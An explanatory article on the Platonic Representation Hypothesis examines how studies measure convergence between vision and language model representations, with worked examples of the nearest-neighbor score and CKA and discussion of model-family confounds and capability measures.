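# Do AI models' representations converge with scale? Model choice, capability measures and low alignment scores

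## How a convergence study is carried out

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is the conjecture that as artificial neural networks grow larger and more competent, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if one has learned only from images and another only from text. Four MIT researchers proposed it in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), a position paper at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper surveyed earlier signs of such convergence and added new experiments. Later critics and defenders have rerun its experiment comparing language models with vision models.

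A neural network processes an input, such as a photograph, in a series of layers. Each layer turns the input into a vector, or list of numbers, which is the input's "representation" in that layer. Training arranges the vectors so that some inputs lie close together and others far apart, and the hypothesis is about this arrangement. In this literature, two models "align" when they arrange the same inputs similarly, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

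### The hypothesis and the reasons for it

The hypothesis takes its name from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows it casts on a wall. Images, captions and sounds correspond to the shadows. Networks trained on enough of this data would recover the same regularities of the world that produced it, even if each network was trained on different data. The hypothesis is that competent networks are becoming more alike and that they are converging on a statistical model of reality, by which Huh and colleagues mean a model of how likely events are to occur together.

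Similarity scores are direct evidence only about whether networks' representations converge, not about whether they converge because they model the same reality. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" notes that networks could also grow alike because developers often aim for systems that reason as people do and favor designs that suit the available hardware.

The paper gives three reasons to expect convergence. First, each task a network must perform rules out some representations, so few remain that work for a great many tasks. Second, larger networks can express more functions, so if a best representation exists, two large networks are more likely to reach it than two small ones, which may stop at different approximations. Third, deep networks tend toward simple solutions even when the training objective doesn't penalize complexity. According to the paper, this tendency should strengthen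 with size, which would keep large networks from settling on different and needlessly complicated solutions. These are reasons to expect similarity to rise, but they don't provide a rate or an expected score.

The paper also works out an idealized case mathematically. Suppose that the world is a sequence of discrete events, and that each event has exactly one image and exactly one caption, which it shares with no other event. Take a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under some smoothness conditions, the inner product of two of its vectors (multiply them entry by entry and add up the results) ends up equal, apart from a constant, to

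$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

This quantity is the pointwise mutual information of the events *a* and *b*. It is positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance and negative if they occur together less often. Swapping every image for its caption changes none of the probabilities, so a network trained on the images and one trained on the captions learn the same table of inner products.

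Real captions break the one-to-one assumption. On the paper's project page, Huh and colleagues note that a picture of an apple shows whether it is red or green, while the word "apple" doesn't specify the color. They accept that two models cannot converge fully if their inputs carry different information. The experiment therefore tests whether something like the ideal result appears in models and data that do not meet its conditions.

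### Comparing models that share no input

Researchers cannot compare two models' vectors entry by entry. The vectors often differ in length. For example, *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026), a critical re-examination of the hypothesis, lists 768 entries for the vision model DINOv2-base and 3,200 for the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. Even when the lengths match, the fortieth entry in one model has no particular relation to the fortieth in another.

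Huh and colleagues compare models by how each one relates inputs to one another. For each model, they compute the similarity between its vectors for every pair of inputs and put the results in a square table, which they call a kernel. If a text model and an image model align, the similarity between the words "apple" and "orange" in the text model should be about the same as the similarity between pictures of the two fruits in the image model.

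Captioned images link the two kinds of data. The vision model receives each image, and the language model receives its caption. The rows and columns of the two models' tables are then in the same order, so the tables can be compared even though neither model has received the other's input.

### From 1,024 captioned images to a score

Huh and colleagues compared existing models from public repositories, using 1,024 image-caption pairs from WIT, a dataset of Wikipedia images and their captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Koepke and colleagues report that the models ranged from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) for BLOOM, from 3 to 13 billion for OpenLLaMA and from 7 to 65 billion for LLaMA. The BLOOM models were BLOOMZ, a version trained further after it had learned to predict text.

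The vision models came in several sizes and from five kinds of training:

- sorting images into the categories of ImageNet-21K, a large labeled collection;
- filling in hidden parts of an image (MAE);
- learning from images without labels, by the method called DINOv2;
- matching images to captions (CLIP);
- CLIP again, followed by extra training on image classification.

Unlike the other vision models, CLIP was trained with language. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same model families, which gave 204 pairs of one vision model and one language model to score.

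All these models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are word fragments in a caption or small patches in an image, and computes a vector for every token in every layer, but the comparison needs one vector per input. For images, Huh and colleagues used the class token, an extra token that gathers information about the whole image. For captions, they averaged the vectors of all tokens. They had also tried using only the caption's last token but found no strong signal. When they placed the caption inside a prompt and then took the last token, the trend looked similar but the scores were slightly lower.

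Transformers tend to produce a few extreme values that could dominate a comparison, so the researchers capped values at the 95th percentile. They also scaled each vector to length 1, so that the inner product of two vectors depends only on the angle between them. An input's nearest neighbors are the inputs whose vectors have the largest inner products with its own.

Now comes the score itself. For each input *i*, find the *k* inputs nearest to it in model A, leaving out *i* itself, and call this set $N_A(i)$. Do the same in model B to get $N_B(i)$. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the share of neighbors that the two sets have in common, averaged over all *n* inputs:

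$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

In the experiment, *n* is 1,024 and *k* is 10. A score of 1 means that every input has the same ten neighbors in both models, and a score of 0 means that no input has any of the same neighbors in both. The order of the ten neighbors and their exact distances do not affect the score.

As a toy example, take five captioned pictures, of a dog, a cat, a horse, a car and a bus. For simplicity, suppose that each model places the items on a line, and let *k* be 2, so that an item's nearest neighbors are the two items closest to it. The vision model puts the dog at 0, the cat at 1, the horse at 3, the car at 7 and the bus at 8. The language model puts the dog at 0, the horse at 1, the cat at 4, the bus at 6 and the car at 7.5.

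| Item | Two nearest, vision model | Two nearest, language model | In common | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | cat, horse | horse, cat | 2 | 1 |
| Cat | dog, horse | bus, horse | 1 | 0.5 |
| Horse | cat, dog | dog, cat | 2 | 1 |
| Car | bus, horse | bus, cat | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bus | car, horse | car, cat | 1 | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 3.5, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.7. This is not very high, because two unrelated models would score 0.5 on average when each item's two neighbors come from only four others. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in general, the expected score for unrelated representations is *k*/(*n* − 1). For ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs, this is just under 0.01, so the score expected by chance in the real experiment is close to zero, at least when a single layer is compared with a single layer.

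### Searching the layers and drawing the plot

Nobody knows beforehand which layers to compare. A vision model with 12 layers and a language model with 32 have 384 possible pairs. For each two models they compared, Huh and colleagues scored every pair of layers, along with a version that joins the layers' features together, and kept the highest score. They took the idea for this layer search from Brain-Score, a project that matches layers of vision networks to brain recordings. The resulting score measures the best match found anywhere in the two models.

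Alignment scores vary widely between pairs of layers, which the reported maximum doesn't show. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) kept the same set-up (1,024 pairs, ten neighbors, class token, averaged text tokens) but published the scores for every pair of layers in newer models. For the vision model DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B, the score peaked at 0.143, between DINOv3's layer 21 and Qwen3-8B's layer 30. High scores appeared mainly in later layers, but the final layers never gave the maximum and were sometimes far from it. Comparing only final layers would have given lower scores, which is a good reason to search all the pairs. However, choosing the highest of several hundred scores also favors matches that are high partly by chance.

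The score is plotted on the vertical axis, and the language model's competence is on the horizontal axis. Huh and colleagues measured competence as 1 minus the model's bits per byte. A language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. If it gave the actual next token a probability of 1/2, that token counts as 1 bit; at a probability of 1/8, it counts as 3 bits. Bits per byte is the total number of bits for a long text divided by the text's length in bytes. Lower is better, so subtracting from 1 places better models further right, and a model at 0.6 bits per byte appears at 0.4. Model families cut text into tokens differently, which makes errors per token hard to compare, so the total is divided by bytes instead.

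In the original paper, this measurement used 4 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Koepke and colleagues also give OpenWebText in one place, but in another they say the measurement was made on the 1,024 captions. The difference matters because competence measured on those captions would not be independent of the data used for the alignment score.

### The published result

Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the vision models' arrangement of the images, and that this relationship was roughly linear. Better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models. CLIP models scored higher than the rest, as expected given that they had learned from captions, and their scores fell after the extra training on image classification. The highest score in the plot was about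 0.16.

A second analysis examined whether better-aligned language models also perform better on tasks. It added newer models, including some from the OLMo, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral series, and compared each model's alignment with DINOv2 to its scores on two benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense inference, scores rose in step with alignment. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the pattern looked more like a sudden rise in scores among the better-aligned models. A separate comparison of 78 vision models with one another also suggested convergence.

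The study compares different models at one moment rather than tracking any model as it grows or improves. Researchers infer convergence from the slope of the plot, reasoning that if more competent models are more alike today, models should become more alike as they improve. The inference is reasonable, but it assumes that the models on the right of the plot differ from those on the left mainly in competence, and not also in training data, architecture or the team that built them.

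### Why the neighbor score and not CKA

The neighbor score was not the authors' first choice. They began with centered kernel alignment, or CKA, a standard measure for comparing networks. Let $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ be the two models' tables of inner products, computed after subtracting each model's average vector from all its vectors. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2\;\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}$$

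which runs from 0 to 1 and takes in every pair of inputs, near or far. Another common measure, which comes from neuroscience, is representational similarity analysis, or RSA. In the version that Koepke and colleagues use, it is the rank correlation between the two models' lists of pairwise distances.

The measures can give quite different scores on the same data. In the toy case above, the neighbor score is 0.7, CKA is about 0.67 and RSA is about 0.46. These scores are on different scales, so they should not be ranked against one another, but the measures also respond to different things. Most of the loss in RSA comes from pairs such as the cat and the bus, which are far apart in the vision model and close in the language model, and from the dog and the cat, which are close in the vision model and far apart in the language model.

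Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend with CKA, even among models of the same modality. They argue that CKA is too strict because it counts the similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and it may not matter much whether two models place these at precisely the same distance. The argument has some force, since most of the 523,776 pairs among 1,024 inputs are unrelated, while the neighbor score uses only the ten items closest to each input.

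To check where the similarity lay, the researchers built a hybrid measure that applies the CKA calculation only to pairs that are near neighbors in both models, then varied the number of neighbors. When that number includes all 1,024 inputs, the hybrid is the same as CKA. As they reduced it, the upward trend became clearer and more consistent across vision models. The finding is therefore about local structure, meaning which inputs lie near each other, and does not extend to the overall arrangement. The researchers also chose their main measure after seeing another give a weak result. They disclosed this and published results for a range of alternatives, noting that the results varied with the measure and with the vision models' training task.

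The weakness under CKA may depend on how CKA is calculated. In their rerun, Gröger and colleagues found that uncorrected CKA scores rose with model scale, and that for the linear version the correlation with the ranking of the language models was 0.86. They attribute most of this rise to the larger models' greater width and depth, not to their representations having more in common.

Huh and colleagues' plot of alignment scores stops near 0.16, while the theoretical maximum is 1. They ask whether such scores indicate strong alignment, with the remaining gap due to noise, or poor alignment "with major differences left to explain", and they leave the question open.

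A convergence study can go wrong at several steps, from choosing the models to fitting the trend line. Three families of language models are a small sample, and predicting text is only one kind of competence. Larger models have longer vectors and more layers to search, and either can raise the alignment score between unrelated representations. Comparing each input's ten nearest neighbors among 1,024 inputs may be a coarse test, because even the nearest may not be similar. Wikipedia captions also leave out much of what the images contain. Even a sound trend line describes only the models tested, and stronger models may not follow it.

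## How the choice of models shapes the trend

Few research groups can afford to train dozens of large networks just to compare their representations, so they download existing ones. Huh and colleagues used off-the-shelf models throughout, as did the researchers who reran their experiment. These models weren't built for such comparisons, and developers with large budgets tend to make the network bigger, give it more data and use a newer training method all at once. If the resulting models are more alike than small, old ones, a plot of alignment against competence cannot show which of these changes is responsible.

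*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik, Linhardt and colleagues, 2024) describes a sample of 64 vision models in which comparing training datasets largely means comparing training methods. Every model trained on ImageNet-21k learned by sorting labeled images into categories. Every model trained on the largest datasets, which contain billions of images, learned by matching images to captions, and no caption-trained model was trained on ImageNet.

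### The 78 vision models

The problem is easiest to see in the experiment in which Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with one another. It led them to write, after Tolstoy, that "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way." The sample was lopsided:

| Models | Architecture | Training |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | ResNet-18 | Contrastive learning on ImageNet-100, Places-365 and 47 other sets of realistic or synthetic images |
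| 11 | ResNet-50 | Contrastive learning on ImageNet-1k, Places-365 and 9 sets of synthetic images |
| 17 | Vision transformers, from "tiny" to "giant" | ImageNet-21k classification, MAE, DINO or CLIP, some with extra training on ImageNet-12k |
| 1 | ResNet-50 | None (random weights) |

A ResNet is a convolutional network, an older design that passes small filters across the image. The number in its name is the number of layers. In contrastive learning, a network learns to produce similar vectors for two altered copies of one image and different vectors for different images. Places-365 is a collection of scene photographs. So 60 of the 78 models were fairly small convolutional networks trained in much the same way, many of them on computer-generated pictures.

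The researchers measured competence with VTAB, a benchmark of 19 image-classification tasks. They trained a linear classifier on each network's vectors without changing the network itself. They counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78 models. They grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbor scores of the pairs within each group. The scores were computed on 1,000 images from Places-365, using ten neighbors. Groups that solved more tasks had higher average scores. On a two-dimensional map of the models, the strong ones formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered.

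Each group's score is an average over pairs of models within the group, so it depends on which models the group contains. The vision transformers include the largest networks in the sample and those trained on the most photographs, so they probably fill the top groups. Two models from the top would then tend to share an architecture and be trained on natural images, while two from the bottom might have been trained on unrelated kinds of artificial images. Some pairs at the top would even share a whole training recipe, as two sizes of the same DINO model do. The average score would therefore rise from bottom to top even if competence had no effect on alignment. This is an inference from the list of models, since Huh and colleagues did not break the result down by architecture or training data.

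Training data is a more likely explanation for the trend than architecture. The 49 ResNet-18s have the same architecture, size and training objective, and differ in almost nothing but their training data. If what they share were enough to make networks alike, the groups with many ResNet-18s should score high, but those are presumably the weak groups, which scored low. The ResNet-18s could also be compared with one another as a check. If the better ones are more alike than the worse ones, neither size nor architecture can be the reason.

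A defender of the hypothesis could argue that it predicts this result. Photographs show the same world whoever collects them, and a network trained on artificial patterns has hardly seen that world, so its representations should differ. On this reading, the finding would be that networks trained on similar images become similar, which is much less surprising than strong networks becoming alike whatever they learned from.

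Ciernik and colleagues come closest to testing this. They left out models trained on specialized or synthetic images, so even their weaker models had learned from large and varied collections of photographs. For each pair of models, they compared CKA similarity with the difference in accuracy. On ImageNet-1k, these were only weakly related, and many pairs of accurate models had low similarity. On datasets confined to one domain, such as flowers or pets, they found a strong relation and no accurate but dissimilar pairs. Because they used CKA and did not sort models into groups, this isn't a direct replication. Still, the ImageNet result is hard to reconcile with the claim that all strong models are alike.

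### Three language families, or two

The main plot, which compares language models with vision models, has a similar weakness. Its 204 points come from only 12 language models, each scored against 17 vision models. Five of the 12 are BLOOMZ models, four are LLaMA and three are OpenLLaMA. OpenLLaMA's developers rebuilt Meta's LLaMA design and trained it on public data, calling the result "an open reproduction of LLaMA." The two families are so similar that, for many purposes, the plot contains two types of language model rather than three.

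The BLOOMZ and LLaMA models differ in training and size as well as competence. BLOOM's training text covers 46 languages, while OpenWebText, the collection used to measure competence, is overwhelmingly English. A model that uses much of its capacity for other languages may predict English text less well and also arrange English captions less finely. Both effects would move the BLOOMZ models toward the lower left of the plot. The largest BLOOMZ model in the plot is also only about as big as the smallest LLaMA model, and BLOOMZ had extra training that the others lacked. Some of the upward slope may therefore reflect the difference between BLOOMZ and LLaMA. This is also an inference, and the published trend line can't confirm it or rule it out.

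The objection applies to the slope of the trend, not to the height of the scores. No language model in the plot comes from the same family as a vision model, so similarity within families cannot explain why LLaMA's representations align with DINOv2's at all. It could explain why LLaMA's representations align with DINOv2's more closely than BLOOMZ's do.

### How pooling creates or hides a trend

This invented example shows how much the choice of models can affect the trend. Two families of three models each have the competence and alignment scores below.

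| | Competence | Alignment, case 1 | Alignment, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 |
| Family B | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14 |
| Correlation over all six models | | 0.88 | −0.05 |

In case 1, alignment doesn't change within either family, but the correlation over all six models is about 0.88 because family B is both more competent and better aligned. In case 2, alignment rises steadily within each family, but the less competent family starts from a higher level, so pooling the models removes the trend.

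The six points in case 1 come from only two model families, so they are not six independent observations, as an ordinary significance test assumes. That test gives a p-value of about 0.02, which many journals would accept as evidence of a real relationship. But even if alignment had nothing to do with competence, there would be a one-half chance that the more competent family had the higher alignment.

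Related models carry less information because whatever is peculiar about a family's data, design or training tends to affect all its members. Survey statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. In a comparison between families, *n* models in families of *m* count as roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent models, where ρ is the correlation between members of the same family. In case 1 the siblings' alignment scores are identical, so ρ is 1 and the six models count as two. If the 12 language models of the main plot came in equal families of four and ρ were 0.8, they would count as about three and a half. (The 0.8 is only for illustration.) Scoring each language model against 17 vision models adds points to the plot but no further language models. The same goes for the 78-model experiment, where a group of ten models yields 45 pairs but is still only ten models.

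Linguists have dealt with this problem for longer. Languages inherit their grammar from common ancestors, so linguists cannot treat French and Spanish as two separate tests of a theory. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes an analysis that groups languages by family. The analysis found that the type of affix a language uses and the type of adposition (prepositions, for instance) go together across families, but it could not determine whether they also go together within families. Similarly, a convergence study that pools its models cannot determine whether a trend across model families also holds within them.

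A remedy is to let each family have its own line. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of what language models know in different languages, does this when it relates accuracy to model size, and warns that ignoring the grouping makes confidence intervals too narrow. For alignment, the equation would be

$$a_m = (\beta_0 + u_f) + (\beta_1 + v_f)\,c_m + \varepsilon_m$$

Here $a_m$ is the alignment score of model *m*, and $c_m$ is its competence measured relative to the average of its family *f*. The term $u_f$ lets a family have higher or lower alignment scores than others, $v_f$ lets it have a steeper or flatter slope, and $\varepsilon_m$ is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient of interest is $\beta_1$, the typical slope within a family, which is 0 in case 1 and clearly positive in case 2. With three families of three to five models each, though, any estimate of $\beta_1$ would be very uncertain.

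A cruder check, which needs no equation, is to leave out one family at a time. If the slope of the main plot remained without BLOOMZ, the contrast between BLOOMZ and LLaMA could not be its only source. If the slope disappeared, that sample would offer little evidence of convergence. A slope within one family is better evidence than a pooled one, but it also has confounds. Larger models in a family have longer vectors and more layers, and Gröger and colleagues showed that both can raise uncorrected scores. Testing more families would also help, and Koepke and colleagues have since tested 55 language models.

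### Objective, data and architecture as causes

The choice of models matters much only if training data, objective and architecture affect similarity. To test whether they do, researchers have to train networks themselves or choose existing ones that differ in a single respect.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small networks with the same architecture and varied the share of training examples the two had in common, from none to all. CKA rose with the overlap in image classifiers and in small language models, with a few exceptions among networks trained to reconstruct images. They then kept the images identical and varied the task. Each image contained a colored shape and a digit. One network might learn to name the shape and another the digit, or both might learn some of the same attributes. CKA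 rose as the tasks overlapped more. Overlap was most strongly linked to CKA when both data and tasks overlapped, although in two sets of image classifiers more overlap went with lower CKA on familiar kinds of images.

These networks were tiny by current standards, and each was compared only with others of the same architecture. But Li and colleagues changed the overlap deliberately, which no study of downloaded models can do. They also point out that GPT, Llama and PaLM were all trained partly on Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. If developers increasingly train on the same pages for the same purposes, their models could grow more alike over the years even if neither size nor competence has any effect of its own.

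In a smaller check, Ciernik and colleagues also isolated the effect of data by comparing versions of four convolutional architectures trained on ImageNet-1k with versions trained on Places-365. Models that were relatively similar on one set of test images were more often relatively similar on another when they had been trained on Places-365. The study's main finding was that the training objective affected the stability of these similarity rankings much more than architecture or size did. Across 23 datasets, the rankings were most stable among models that had learned from images without labels or captions. The pattern held with six reference models that combined three objectives with two architectures. However, the models most similar to one another were those trained on captions.

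In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025) held the training data fixed by comparing 35 vision models all trained on ImageNet-1k. They defined a family as a combination of architecture and training method and tested how clearly each similarity measure separates families. Under RSA, the average similarity within families exceeded the average between families by almost four standard deviations. The gap was smaller under measures that first fit a flexible mapping from one model to the other, about two standard deviations for one such measure and about one for another. Families therefore remain recognizable even when their members are trained on the same images, though a wide gap in these units doesn't mean that different families are very dissimilar. When Wu and colleagues merged all the measures, ResNets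 trained without labels were closer to transformers trained without labels than to ResNets trained with labels. Training method thus mattered more than architecture in this comparison, as it did in the work of Ciernik and colleagues.

For language models, there is less evidence on architecture, and it is partly contradictory. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared models from eight families and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained networks with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. They conclude that much of the apparent convergence comes from architecture. The result for untrained networks does show that a high CKA need not reflect anything the models have learned. But because training lowered the similarity, the study doesn't show that architecture makes trained models alike. CKA can also be high by chance when vectors are long and there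 are few inputs, which may account for part of the 0.864.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports higher CKA among three models that read text only from left to right than between any of them and FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. The neighbor score, the measure used in the main plot, did not separate the two designs. Four models are too few to settle much, and the paper notes that models with different architectures also differ in training objective and data.

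Family may also matter less among language models than among vision models. On one of their measures, Koepke and colleagues found agreement of about 0.95 between vision models of the same family but only about 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. Six language models from several families ordered captions within a category similarly, with agreement of 0.94 to 0.98. This somewhat reduces the concern that family differences explain the trend in the main plot, but doesn't remove it. Scores in that plot only reach about 0.16, so a small difference between families could produce much of the slope.

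Even models with the same architecture and equal competence can have different representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) describes small networks that recognized handwritten digits about equally well but kept traces of their different training histories after 50,000 further training steps. The result is for one small network design and one easy dataset, so it is best read as proof that this can happen.

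### The case for a varied sample

Researchers should also compare models from different families, because agreement is stronger evidence of a deeper cause when the models differ more. Two LLaMA models may agree because they share data, code and design, so their agreement is weak evidence. Most of those explanations don't apply if a convolutional network trained on scenes agrees with a transformer trained on captions. This is the best defense of the mixed samples that Huh and colleagues used, and it fits their hypothesis, which is about networks that differ in architecture, objective and data.

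Shared ancestry is a poor explanation for some earlier findings of similarity between networks. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one vision network to the later layers of another by training a small connecting layer between them. The combined network still worked well when one had been trained on ImageNet and the other on Places-365. Others joined networks trained with labels to networks trained without them, or found individual units that respond to the same patterns in many different vision models. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) likewise cites similarities across datasets, objectives and modalities as signs of universality. Joining two networks shows only that their representations are compatible, not that they are the same, because the connecting layer can translate between them.

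This evidence supports the claim that unlike models agree to some degree. Convergence is the further claim that agreement increases with competence, and variety in the sample helps test that only if it is spread evenly across weak and strong models. If the weak models come from fifty different datasets and the strong ones from five, the strong models will look more alike than the weak ones, whatever effect competence has. A fair sample would need both similar and dissimilar models at each level of competence.

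Nobody can assemble such a sample entirely from public repositories, but researchers can train part of it. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and colleagues (2025) varied the size of DINOv3 models, the length of their training and the type of images they learned from, independently of one another. They compared the models with human brains, not language models. Scoring a similar set against language models from many families would show whether alignment still rises with size when the training images stay the same.

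## Size and competence as measures of capability

Huh and colleagues describe convergence mainly as an effect of scale. They conjecture that larger models and more varied data and tasks drive it, and that vision and language models become more alike as both get larger. However, the horizontal axis of their main plot is performance at predicting text, not model size or data. The plot can therefore only support the claim that language models which predict text better align more closely with vision models.

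That is different from claiming that larger models, or models better at reasoning, align more. Developers can improve a model's text prediction without adding parameters, by training it for longer or on better text. They can improve its mathematics by training it on more mathematical text, which may do little to change how it represents photo captions. In the models available in 2024, size, text prediction and reasoning mostly rose together, so a plot of alignment against any of them would probably have sloped upward.

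The reasons for expecting convergence also concern different quantities. One argument is that larger networks have more capacity, and another is that they tend more strongly toward simplicity. Both are about size, although Huh and colleagues make the capacity argument conditional on sufficient data. The argument from the number of tasks is about tasks and data, and it could hold for a small model with a great deal of training. If size had no effect once data was held fixed, that would weaken the capacity and simplicity arguments but not the task argument.

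### What each measure captures and misses

The number of parameters is easy to look up for an open model, and it limits how complicated a function the model can express. But it doesn't reflect training, and models of similar size can differ more than tenfold in the amount of text they were trained on. Size is therefore a poor measure for comparing the capability of models from different generations. Meta reported in 2023 that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA outperformed GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, on most benchmarks. The parameter count can also be ambiguous. Mixtral 8×7B, which Huh and colleagues included in their second analysis, has about 47 billion parameters but uses only about 13 billion of them for any one token.

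Bits per byte does reflect training. It is very close to the next-token prediction error that language models are trained to minimize. It requires no questions or answer key, and because it is averaged over a long text, it can show small differences between models.

However, a model also scores well when the test text resembles its training text. Koepke and colleagues, for example, measured bits per byte on Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of OpenWebText. The captions used for the alignment score also come from Wikipedia, so a model that has learned a lot from Wikipedia could predict Wikitext well and represent finer differences between the captions without being more capable in general. Further training to follow instructions may also make a model better at answering questions but worse at predicting ordinary web pages.

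Benchmark scores are closer to what people usually mean by capability, but each benchmark distinguishes models only over a limited range. On a test with four answer options, such as MMLU, guessing yields about 25%, so the weakest models cluster around that score even if their abilities differ. Strong models cluster near the maximum. Koepke and colleagues note that HellaSwag and Wikitext are increasingly saturated for recent models. If alignment kept rising among models that had reached a benchmark's ceiling, a plot of alignment against benchmark score would show them in a vertical column at the right, and no line fitted to the plot could describe the rise.

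Some analyses replace the scores with ranks. In their second analysis, Huh and colleagues colored each model by its rank in text-prediction score. Ranks are useful when a relationship is curved or when one extreme model would dominate the fit, but they discard the distances between models. Suppose four models have competence scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and alignment scores of 0.10, 0.14, 0.150 and 0.151. The rank correlation is a perfect 1, even though alignment has almost stopped rising. Ranks also depend on the sample, since adding one model in the middle changes the rank of every model above it.

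### The same 19 models on six measures

Koepke and colleagues tested how much the choice of measure matters. They used the 19 language models from across Huh and colleagues' two analyses, which are the 12 models in the main plot plus two OLMo models, two Gemma models, Mistral-7B, Mixtral 8×7B and Llama-3-70B. For each measure of competence, they fitted a straight line predicting the alignment score and calculated R², the share of the variation in alignment scores that the line accounts for. They then averaged the results over four sizes of DINOv2.

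| Measure | What it tests | R², neighbor score | R², RSA | R², CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Common-sense inference | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Wikitext | Text prediction | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

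Every row in a column uses the same models and alignment scores, so the differences within a column come entirely from the measure of competence. A line based on HellaSwag accounts for three quarters of the variation in the neighbor score, compared with a third for GSM8K. A plot with GSM8K on the horizontal axis would have been much less persuasive. When alignment is measured with CKA, no measure of competence accounts for even a third of the variation.

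Koepke and colleagues attribute the pattern to HellaSwag and Wikitext being close to the training objective. This is clearly true of Wikitext. In HellaSwag, a model picks which of four endings best continues a short description, which is also a kind of text prediction. But many of the descriptions come from video captions, so the benchmark may favor models that have learned what everyday scenes look like. That would be a separate reason for its scores to track the alignment score more closely.

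ARC fits the explanation less well. Koepke and colleagues classify this set of school science questions as a reasoning benchmark, yet its R² is nearly as high as Wikitext's. Whether better reasoning goes with higher alignment in this sample therefore depends on which benchmark is used to measure reasoning.

The low figure for GSM8K may partly be a floor effect. Most of the 19 models are weak at mathematics, and Huh and colleagues found that scores rose sharply only among the better-aligned ones. A straight line fits that pattern poorly even if the underlying relationship is strong.

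A floor is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Herbst and colleagues found something similar in a newer sample. They compared 21 language models, including Qwen and DeepSeek models, with DINOv3, using detailed image descriptions written by people. Alignment correlated with ARC (0.73) and MMLU (0.66), but not significantly with GSM8K. They suggest that ARC and MMLU require factual knowledge about the world that vision models may represent in a similar way, whereas arithmetic has less to do with what things look like. This is plausible but untested. Another possibility is that some developers have trained specifically for mathematics, which would raise GSM8K scores without much changing how the models represent the descriptions relative to one another.

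Nineteen models are too few to establish the exact order of the measures. An R² of 0.75 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.87, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.68 to 0.95 if the models are treated as independent. On the same assumption, the R² of 0.34 for GSM8K corresponds to a correlation of about 0.58, with an interval of about 0.17 to 0.82. The two intervals overlap, and the real uncertainty is larger because some models belong to the same families. But both figures come from the same models, so the gap between them is better established than the separate intervals suggest. The R² values describe only this sample, and most of the fitted lines fail on newer models.

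### Holding one measure fixed

If size and competence both correlate with alignment, a partial correlation can help show which of them matters. It measures how two quantities correlate after removing what a third predicts about each. For size and alignment, one fitted line predicts size from competence and another predicts alignment from competence. The partial correlation is the correlation between the errors of the two lines. If it is positive, models that are larger than their competence predicts also tend to be better aligned than their competence predicts.

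With *s* for size, *a* for alignment and *c* for competence, the formula is

$$r_{sa\cdot c} = \frac{r_{sa} - r_{sc}\,r_{ca}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-r_{ca}^2)}}$$

In an invented example, the correlation is 0.70 between size and alignment, 0.80 between competence and alignment, and 0.85 between size and competence. The numerator is 0.70 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.02 and the denominator is about 0.316, so the correlation between size and alignment is only about 0.06 with competence held fixed. For competence and alignment with size held fixed, the numerator is 0.80 − 0.85 × 0.70 = 0.205 and the denominator is about 0.376, which gives about 0.54. In this example, competence accounts for nearly all of the correlation between size and alignment.

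Larger models may align more because size makes them more competent, and holding competence fixed removes that effect. The capacity argument implies something similar, since a network that gets closer to the best representation should also perform better. A partial correlation near zero would therefore be evidence only against an effect of size that doesn't depend on competence. A clearly positive one would also be hard to interpret, because Gröger and colleagues showed that width and depth can raise alignment scores by chance.

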